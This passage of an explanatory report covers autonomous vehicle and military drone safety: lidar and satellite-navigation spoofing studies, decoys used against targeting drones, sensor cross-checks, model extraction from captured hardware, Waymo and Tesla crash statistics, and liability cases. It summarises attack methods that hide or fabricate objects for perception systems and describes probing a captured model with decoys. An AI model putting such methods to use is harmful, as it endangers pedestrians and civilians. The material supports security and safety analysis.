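Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested both effects in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at a security conference in February 2025. On a private road, a car with a lidar on its roof approached a pedestrian standing beside the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. The detection software didn't control the car, so the experiment tested only one component on a moving vehicle.

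The results were less clear for a lidar that marks its pulses with a kind of fingerprint. At 40 to 50 metres, the attack hid the pedestrian every time, while the detector missed the pedestrian 30% of the time without an attack. At 20 to 30 metres, the attack hid the pedestrian 50% of the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without it.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a complete vehicle, a development platform driven by the open-source program Autoware.ai. It stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h when attacked. In another test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there until the attack ended. The platform relied on a single lidar to detect obstacles. Commercial robotaxis have more sensors and, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge, may have their own countermeasures.

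False echoes can also make a car miscalculate its position, because many self-driving cars locate themselves by matching lidar readings to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests with real ground vehicles, false echoes caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in three popular matching programs. That is more than the width of a typical lane, so a car that relied on the result could steer towards the wrong lane.

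Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. A transmitter that imitates those signals, a technique called spoofing, can make the receiver calculate a false position. When someone jams the signals, the drone's software can detect the loss and switch to camera navigation, but a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal. If the false position drifts by one metre per second, the drone is 600 metres off course after ten minutes. Camera navigation gives the drone a second estimate of its position to compare with the receiver's.

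### Decoys in Ukraine

An army can build a decoy without knowing anything about the drone's software. In November 2026 Russian troops were placing mannequins in uniform and pickup trucks with mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. The Ukrainian agency says the decoys are probably a response to drones that can identify targets themselves, and that there is no reliable data on whether they work. A detector that labels a mannequin as a soldier is applying what it learned from pictures of soldiers. A drone that attacks the mannequin explodes beside the road, where civilians may be passing.

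A thermal camera can expose a cold mannequin, but some decoys also imitate heat. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Telegraph, describes inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems that Russia gets from Chinese manufacturers. Some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. The manufacturers claim certain models reproduce the heat and radio signals of the real equipment. Ukraine also uses replicas, some of them wooden.

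A decoy doesn't have to be a very accurate copy to work. On 26 January 2026 a Russian BM-35 drone hit a mock F-16 fighter at an airfield about 200 km from the front. The drone's video showed a misshapen air intake and drooping wings, and the Russian unit later admitted that the aircraft was a fake, according to Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje*. The newspaper doesn't specify whether a person or software chose the target. Decoys fooled people long before drones carried AI, so the attack is not evidence of a weakness specific to onboard models.

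Enough decoys can make even cheap attack drones expensive to use. If four out of every five objects hit by the $550 guided drones in the earlier example are decoys, each hit on a real vehicle costs $5,500 instead of $1,100. An army can program its drones to attack only moving vehicles, but they will then ignore real ones that are parked. A reconnaissance drone could watch a parked vehicle for hours to see whether anyone uses it, but this occupies the drone and gives a real target time to leave.

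### What cross-checks cost

The usual protection against a deceived sensor is to compare its readings with another sensor's, so designers have to decide what the car does when the two disagree. In the table, an attacker has deceived the lidar and the camera is working properly.

| Rule | Attacker hides a real object | Attacker adds a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an object | The car brakes | The car brakes needlessly |
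| Brake only if both report it | The car doesn't brake | The car drives on |

The first rule is safer for pedestrians, but it also makes the car brake for each sensor's accidental false alarms. Real software usually weighs the sensors against each other instead of using either rule. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, describes how a false laser return can lead to a collision when the lidar reading outweighs the others. Cars that rely only on cameras, as Tesla's mainly do, avoid laser spoofing but have no lidar to check a misleading image against.

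An attacker can also try to deceive two kinds of sensor at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a coordinated attack on cameras and lidar that builds on known attacks on each. The attacker has to make the false object match in both, which is harder than deceiving one sensor but defeats a check that only tests whether the two sensors agree.

Confirmation from outside the car can be false too. In one proposed system, cars share what they detect so that each can see round corners. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes feeding false data into such a system in simulation. The deceived car braked needlessly on 9 of 12 clear roads, slowing by 11.7 km/h on average. In 4 of 10 other cases, false data delayed its braking for a stopped vehicle. The paper's defence detected the attack in all 22 runs, although an attacker who knew about it might adapt.

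Software can also check whether readings are consistent over time. If a car's estimated position jumps 4.2 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, the implied speed is 42 metres per second, which would not match the readings from its motion sensors. The same error spread over a minute is only 7 centimetres per second and is much harder to distinguish from ordinary inaccuracy. Waiting for several consistent frames before braking removes some false objects but leaves less distance in which to stop, as Uber's one-second wait did in Tempe.

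Lidar makers could give their pulses more complex fingerprints, but Sato and colleagues say this requires more laser power, which may harm people's eyes, and would reduce the sensor's range. They recommend software that recognises the unusual pattern of points an attack produces, and suggest that the car slow down when the software detects one.

Slowing down or stopping causes its own problems when the alarm is false. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each drive ten hours a day and check their sensors ten times a second. That makes 360 million checks a day, so even one false alarm in 10 million would cause 36 needless stops a day. An attacker who only wants to block a road can also trigger the alarm deliberately.

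An attack drone faces a similar problem. If it aborts whenever its sensors disagree, a defender can protect a real tank by making them disagree about it, but if it attacks anyway, it may hit a decoy or a civilian vehicle. The army often loses a drone that aborts, because a small drone near the end of its range may not have enough battery to return. Extra sensors would reduce the disagreements the software can't resolve, but they add weight and can cost more than the guidance module.

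### What a captured computer gives away

Someone who extracts the model from a captured computer has the same full access to it that Eykholt and colleagues had to their classifier. They justified assuming such access partly by arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a close approximation of a car's model from the vehicle. Wang and colleagues, who had to guess at the cars' software, mostly failed. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest why access to the actual model is valuable.

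The computer may also hold maps, recordings of passengers and the credentials a robotaxi uses to contact its company. An enemy with access to a drone's computer could learn the drone's route, the objects it attacks and the confidence score it requires.

Encryption scrambles these files so only someone with the key can read them. It works best when the computer is switched off and the key is inside a chip that resists tampering. The module that investigators read after the Zaporizhzhia strike had no such protection. If each machine has its own key, breaking into one doesn't unlock the rest of the fleet. Digital signatures, a related method, let a car reject a software update that didn't come from its manufacturer.

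But the computer has to unscramble the model to run it, and a well-equipped laboratory may then be able to copy it from the computer's memory. The enemy may not need a copy if the captured computer still works, because engineers can show it pictures of different decoys and keep the ones it classifies as targets. Burbano and colleagues tested their signs in a similar way, using only a model's outputs.

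An army can make decoys less effective by regularly replacing the AI model in its drones. Decoys that exploit a quirk of the old model may then stop working, but an inflatable tank that looks and radiates heat like a real one will probably fool the new model too.

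## How safety is measured, and what the figures leave out

A city that admits robotaxis wants to know whether they injure fewer people than human drivers do, and an army that replaces the model in its drones needs to know whether the new one makes fewer mistakes. Cities can use some public data, most of it about Waymo. Armies and manufacturers publish little about their drones beyond hit rates.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

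Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
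|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals in the table can be calculated from Waymo's crash counts by assuming that crashes happen at random around a steady average. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because Waymo had only three such crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had.

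The reduction varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 15. But Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, a reduction of only 48%. A robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind by an inattentive driver.

### An outside check

Waymo's researchers developed this method in a series of peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and sorts the crashes into eleven types. Peer reviewers examine the reasoning but don't normally recount the crashes, and Waymo has an interest in the result because it is studying its own product. But it publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so others can repeat the calculation.

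The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, did its own count in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The count started with 1,692 federal crash records from all driverless car companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, and others described events that were not crashes or happened off public roads, which left 736 incidents. The researchers read the descriptions of these and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

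Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these more serious crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million on similar roads in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75%.

Results for single cities and crash types are much less certain. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than human drivers', but this was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's newer data on cyclists is more informative, with 9 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

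Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because no federal rule requires companies to report them. Two of them had also co-written a checklist for such studies with Waymo employees. Neither fact is likely to explain the result. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, its crash rate would look about 9% lower than it was, far less than the 68% difference they found.

Empty cars are a more serious complication, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside who could be injured. Four-fifths of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with just over half of those with occupied cars. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as injury crashes, even though its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board.

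### Which human drivers to compare with

Police records miss many crashes between human drivers, whereas robotaxi companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers never reach the police, so Waymo multiplies the recorded human rate by about 1.47 (100/68) to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo concedes that the national estimate may not fit its cities. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which favours human drivers if police records miss some of those too.

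The choice of streets can make a bigger difference. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap, because its figure would still be about 4.6 without it. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. That weighting is reasonable, because dense districts have more crashes per mile, but it greatly affects the headline result. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but would be only 47% below the lower one. Comparing Waymo with the lower figure is unfair, however, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that might never reach a police record.

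Both comparisons also leave out freeways, so the crash and mileage data behind Waymo's claim don't measure how safely its cars drive through freeway roadworks.

Some critics, cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), argue that Waymo's result mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because it compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones. Insurance claims can test this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than the latest generation of them. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains very little of the difference, although Waymo employees worked on that study too.

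Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to using the average driver as a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi safe. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. It can't turn the comparison into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive.

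### What federal reports reveal about Tesla

Federal crash reports don't include mileage, so they can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across every company that files these reports. This can show that an unusual share of a company's crashes happen at junctions, but not whether its vehicles crash often.

Tesla reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The news site Electrek divided roughly 800,000 paid miles by 14 and got one crash every 57,000 miles. According to Fortune (2026), Electrek concluded that the robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do.

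That comparison mixes minor crashes with ones serious enough to report. Tesla's 14 include a car that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which a human driver might never have reported. Teoh and colleagues judged only 18% of Waymo's incidents to be serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report. If the same share applied to Tesla, two or three of the 14 would count, or about three per million miles. That is near the human rate, but two or three crashes are too few to support any conclusion. Tesla also launched the service with human safety monitors in the cars, who may have prevented other crashes.

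By November 2026 the federal database held 43 reports about Tesla's robotaxis. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to an Electrek analysis cited in UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*. Tesla can withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information. It did so for four Cybercab crashes in September with a test driver on board, including one at 53 mph and one that put a person in hospital, so outsiders can't tell what the software did or who was at fault. The robotaxi total also excludes these four crashes, because they are in a separate database for driver assistance.

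In five of the robotaxi crashes, a remote operator had taken control of the car. One drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so the five crashes could mean that remote driving is dangerous or just that it is common.

In October 2026 Tesla reported that its cars had driven 3.1 million miles without a driver since 22 January and that nobody had been hurt, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If so, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having none. Teoh and colleagues found a lower rate for Austin, where most of the miles were driven. At that rate, human drivers would have had 4.4 injury crashes and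 the chance of none would be about 1 in 80, so luck is an unlikely explanation in either case.

But Tesla's robotaxis mostly drive slowly in limited areas, where human drivers may also injure fewer people than the city average. The record is also too short to show much about serious injuries. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, human drivers would average about half a serious crash in 3.1 million miles, so most fleets of ordinary drivers would have none over that distance.

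Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, and to stop companies from withholding whole descriptions. Their method of reading each report by hand won't keep up as fleets grow.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for them. In 2016 the American research institute RAND calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers, whose crashes then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles.

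If the fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be about e^(−1.09n/100,000,000). This chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, so driving that far without a death would show with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is lower than human drivers'. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in February 2026, that distance would take about 69 weeks.

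The number of miles the fleet would need depends on the human death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.4, the fleet would need only 214 million miles.

Even a much safer fleet could easily fail this test. Robotaxis with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. One death, even in a crash where someone speeds into a stationary robotaxi, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The extra miles would take 40 weeks at Waymo's pace.

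The calculation also assumes that the same driver drove every mile. A software update can change how all the cars drive, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. If a company replaces its software every six weeks, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week covers 24 million miles with each version. Human drivers would cause about 0.26 deaths over that distance, so a death-free record for one version is almost no evidence that it is safer than a human driver.

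Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions and points out that researchers have long done the same with different versions of emergency braking. This is a sound way to measure the fleet's record so far, but it can hide a recent decline in safety. For example, if a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and a new release then doubles that rate for 20 million miles, the overall rate rises only to 0.72.

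Such a change shows up much sooner in less severe crashes because they are more common. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would have about 11 injury crashes in four weeks at the old rate and about 21 at the new one. A company that tracked each release separately would probably notice within a month or two, but some people would already have been hurt.

### What a rate per mile leaves out

A stopped robotaxi adds no miles and usually no crashes, so it could delay an ambulance long enough for a patient to die without changing the crash rate. Waymo's figures do include crashes in which another driver hits one of its stationary cars, but they would not include the ambulance that a Waymo car held up during the San Francisco blackout. A similar count for Baidu would leave out the passengers stranded in Wuhan.

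Averages also don't show whether a fleet's cars get stuck one at a time or all at once. A useful measure would include the largest number of cars stuck at one time and the total number of minutes they blocked emergency vehicles.

The figures also leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, such as entering a closed construction zone. According to Infobae, Philip Koopman argues that summary safety figures can work as public relations by making such cases, along with traffic jams and minor incidents, seem unimportant.

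Fleet growth can also raise the number of crashes even as the crash rate falls. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road, while its crashes per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The rate is the right figure for deciding whether a robotaxi is safer than the car it replaces, but a hospital or fire station needs to know the total number of crashes.

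### The missing error rates for drones

Unlike crash rates, drone hit rates measure success rather than harm. When a Ukrainian pilot reports that about half of 20 guided drones hit, he is counting impacts. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and 50 hit vehicles, five of which are civilian. If the army counts every impact, its hit rate is 50%, the same as if all 50 vehicles had been military. If it counts the five as misses, the rate is 45%, which doesn't distinguish a drone that hit a bus from one that fell in a field.

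A figure comparable to Waymo's would need different data:

| | Robotaxi | Attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Crashes with an injury | Wrongly chosen targets; civilians killed or wounded |
| Exposure | Miles driven | Attacks, and how many civilians and civilian vehicles were nearby |
| Human comparison | Drivers on the same streets | Pilots attacking in similar places under similar jamming |
| Record | Crash reports required by law | Video from another drone, or an inspection on the ground |

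The number of civilians nearby matters because of the base-rate problem, so one overall error rate would be misleading.

Armies launch enough drones to measure how often an attack hits the wrong object. About 300 attacks in a row without such an error would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. An army would have to restart the count after replacing the model, and perhaps after the enemy introduced a new decoy. Trials on a test range could supply part of the evidence if testers placed civilian vehicles among the targets and counted how often the software chose one.

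Checking real attacks is much harder because a drone with no radio rarely leaves a usable recording. The people who could inspect the site are often on the enemy's side of the front and have reasons to exaggerate or conceal civilian deaths.

An army that does have the figures has good reasons to keep them secret. Error rates could show the enemy which decoys work, and hit rates at different distances from a jammer could show where to put more jammers. A record of wrongly chosen targets might also become evidence against the commanders who kept using the drone. Robotaxi companies have commercial secrets too, but NHTSA can order them to report crashes, while no outside regulator has that power over an army at war.

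### Safety cases and standards

The crash rate of a new version of the software is known only after it has been on the road. To decide whether to release it, developers write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo says it approves each release through this kind of process and uses crash statistics afterwards to check whether the process works. The company's stated goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". It divides hazards into groups and sets criteria for each, but its public description doesn't give the thresholds a release has to meet.

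UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for driverless vehicles and similar machines should cover. The developer makes specific claims, supports each one with evidence, and chooses measurements that would expose a false claim once the vehicles are in use. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate.

A developer might claim that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus less than once in 100,000 encounters. Before release, simulations and test drives support the claim. The fleet then meets 20,000 stopped buses in its first month and illegally passes two of them. At the claimed rate, the expected number would be less than 0.2, and the chance of two or more would be under 2%. The claim is probably false, and the developer has to revisit it even though nobody was hurt and the injury rate hasn't changed.

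ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't tell a puddle from a deep flood. Developers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous. They reduce the known dangers through redesign or narrower operating conditions, and search for unknown ones by driving, simulating and studying incidents.

Miles driven help estimate how much is still unknown. If a fleet drives 10 million miles without meeting a particular hazard, that hazard probably occurs less than once in 3.3 million miles. But there may be hundreds of hazards that rare. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet a hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles about every two and a half weeks. If there were 100 different hazards that rare, the fleet would have about 40 encounters a week.

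A safety case is only as good as its claims, which the developer writes. If the developer claims that injuries will be few but makes no claim about blocked ambulances, a blackout like San Francisco's might not disprove anything in the case. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment partly to catch such omissions, but the public can't judge the result unless the developer publishes its claims and measurements.

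## Who answers for harm on the road

A safe fleet can still injure people, and someone hit by a robotaxi needs to know who has to pay for her treatment and whether anyone broke the law.

In a hypothetical crash, an empty robotaxi comes up behind a stationary bin lorry. The car prompts a remote agent to say whether the lorry is parked, and the agent says yes. The car pulls out to pass and hits a pedestrian crossing in front of the lorry, breaking her leg. A leasing company owns the car, a robotaxi company operates it, and a third company wrote the driving software.

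### Whom the pedestrian can sue

In most American states, an injured person can sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. She has to show that the defendant owed her that care and didn't take it, and that this failure caused her injury.

Her claim against the leasing company is the weakest. The company wasn't careless if it supplied a roadworthy car, and a 2005 federal law protects companies that lease out vehicles from liability merely for owning them. Her claim against the operator is stronger, because the operator decides where the cars drive, in what weather and with how many remote agents. If its cars had repeatedly misjudged stationary lorries and it kept them in service unchanged, she could argue that it was careless.

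The remote agent may also have been careless, for example if the video showed the lorry's crew at work in the road. An employer normally has to pay for mistakes its employees make on the job, so the claimant's lawyers would pursue the agent's employer, which has insurance. If the agent works for a contractor abroad, the robotaxi company may argue that the contractor should pay. The company would find it harder to blame the agent for everything, because companies such as Waymo insist that the car checks the agent's advice and stays in control.

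If a test car harmed someone, the safety driver behind the wheel would probably be the first suspect, but an empty car has no safety driver.

That leaves the software maker. She could accuse it of careless testing or use product liability, which requires proof that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

### Proving that a trained network was defective

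Florida uses two tests for a defective design, according to Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. California has similar tests, and a claimant there needs to meet only one, according to the Daily Journal's *Autonomous vehicles* (2023).

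Ordinary people know what to expect from a brake pedal but have less idea how well a network should predict that someone will step out from behind a lorry, so the pedestrian's lawyers would probably look for a better design. They are unlikely to find a faulty line of code in a trained network, but they could propose a rule that slows the car to walking pace beside any stationary lorry. Experts could then rerun the recorded scene in simulation with and without the rule. If the car stopped in time in 80 of 100 runs with the rule and in 10 of 100 without it, that would be good evidence that the lack of the rule caused the injury.

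In Florida, a plaintiff suing a manufacturer must show that the defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the injury. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the manufacturer wins. A manufacturer also doesn't have to choose the safest possible design, as long as the one it chose isn't unreasonably dangerous.

The reruns require the recording, the exact version of the software and a simulator that can run it, and the defendant usually has all three.

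### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury applied Florida's rules to Tesla in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a level 2 driver-assistance system, so McGee was still the driver. He had pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, overriding the system's limit of 45 mph on that road. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

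McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or 11 seconds at that speed. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

The plaintiffs mainly attacked Tesla engineers' choices about when drivers could use Autopilot, and didn't have to explain how its software reached each decision. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee switch it on along a two-lane county road. The plaintiffs' experts said Cadillac's rival system already blocked use outside its operating conditions.

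They also said Tesla did too little to make drivers pay attention. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off after repeated warnings. He often cancelled them by shifting into park and back into drive. One expert believed a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

The car detected the SUV and a pedestrian but neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself, because outsiders can't see how the systems depend on one another. Bloom let the case go to trial anyway, because an injury can have several causes and the plaintiffs had enough evidence that Autopilot's design was one of them. Someone injured by a robotaxi could use the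 same approach by challenging the operating conditions or the missing safeguards, without having to explain the network's output.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. The compensation is Tesla's share of the losses, which the jury put at about $129 million. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a chance to settle for $60 million before the trial.

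The verdict isn't final. Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, and on 9 November Tesla was still urging the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to do so (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce support Tesla and warn that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

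Even if the verdict is upheld, it won't settle how to divide the blame for a robotaxi crash. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee, the driver, and a robotaxi has no human driver.

### The safety driver and the moral crumple zone

After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The authorities said she had been watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another. They also argued that Uber shared the blame, partly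 because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator of an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little control over what the machine did. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447.

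Vasquez's case partly fits the description. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on her to intervene, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them. But her task was to watch the road, and the NTSB found that her failure to do so was the main cause of the crash. A prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only". Elish's argument is about whether the operator's share of the blame is proportionate, so it can hold even if the operator is at fault. The Florida jury divided responsibility in percentages, which a guilty plea by one person can't do.

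Remote agents could end up in the same position. The agent in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo car that it wasn't facing an active school bus made an identifiable mistake, which is easier to explain to the public than a prediction error in a network. An investigation that stopped at the agent's mistake would not explain why the car needed the answer or why there was no second check.

### What Cruise paid for

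After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman in San Francisco, the company was fined for incomplete reporting, not for the way the car drove. At the time, NHTSA required companies to report certain crashes within a day and to update the report on the tenth day. Both of Cruise's reports left out that the car had started moving again and dragged her, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November 2023, a month after the crash.

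Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October. But when Cruise employees tried to show it at a meeting that morning, technical trouble kept the part with the dragging from playing, and they didn't mention the dragging. The written report that followed left it out too.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also had to report regularly on its mileage by zip code, its software updates and its traffic violations. It then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The prosecutors deferred the charge for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement.

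The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, also fined Cruise $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum penalty, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. A CPUC employee requested the video on 5 October and received it two weeks later.

The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman nearly four times as much, $8 million, in a settlement, according to SFist (2024). Losing its permits and the public's trust did Cruise more damage than these payments. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

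### Who holds the logs

Investigators of both crashes depended on recordings that the company held. In the Benavides case, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, McGee's car sent a file with its camera data to Tesla's servers moments after the collision and marked its own copy for deletion. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the file. In 2024 a hacker working with their lawyers found the deleted copy on a chip from the car, along with proof that Tesla had received the original. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy on its central database.

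The file showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian at 116 feet (35 metres). At 62 mph, it would have covered those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs used this to show that the car had recognised the danger without warning McGee. Tesla said the file proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. It also said it had been clumsy, not dishonest, in handling the file. Bloom didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the file on purpose, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data.

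The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the file from a car today.

Most new American cars also have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar readings around a crash. Under a 2015 federal law, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. That protects an ordinary motorist's privacy, but a robotaxi's owner or lessee is likely to be one of the companies the pedestrian is suing. The recorder also doesn't store what the network detected or what a remote agent told the car. Her lawyers can ask a court to order the company to hand over those records, but they first have to know the records exist.

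A regulator could make this easier by requiring companies to preserve the full recording, the software version and the agent's messages after every injury, and to give a copy to an independent body.

### Permits, recalls and the Cybercab

A regulator that issues permits can act long before a court reaches a verdict. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways. China's government stopped issuing new permits to the whole industry after the Wuhan outage. These decisions can keep a dangerous car off the road, but they don't compensate people who have been injured.

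Recalls don't either, though they require the manufacturer to describe a defect and its remedy in public, which can help an injured person show what the company knew and when. But the company writes the description, and the remedy may not end the problem, as with Waymo's school bus recall. Under federal law, meeting the government's safety standards also doesn't exempt a manufacturer from injury claims.

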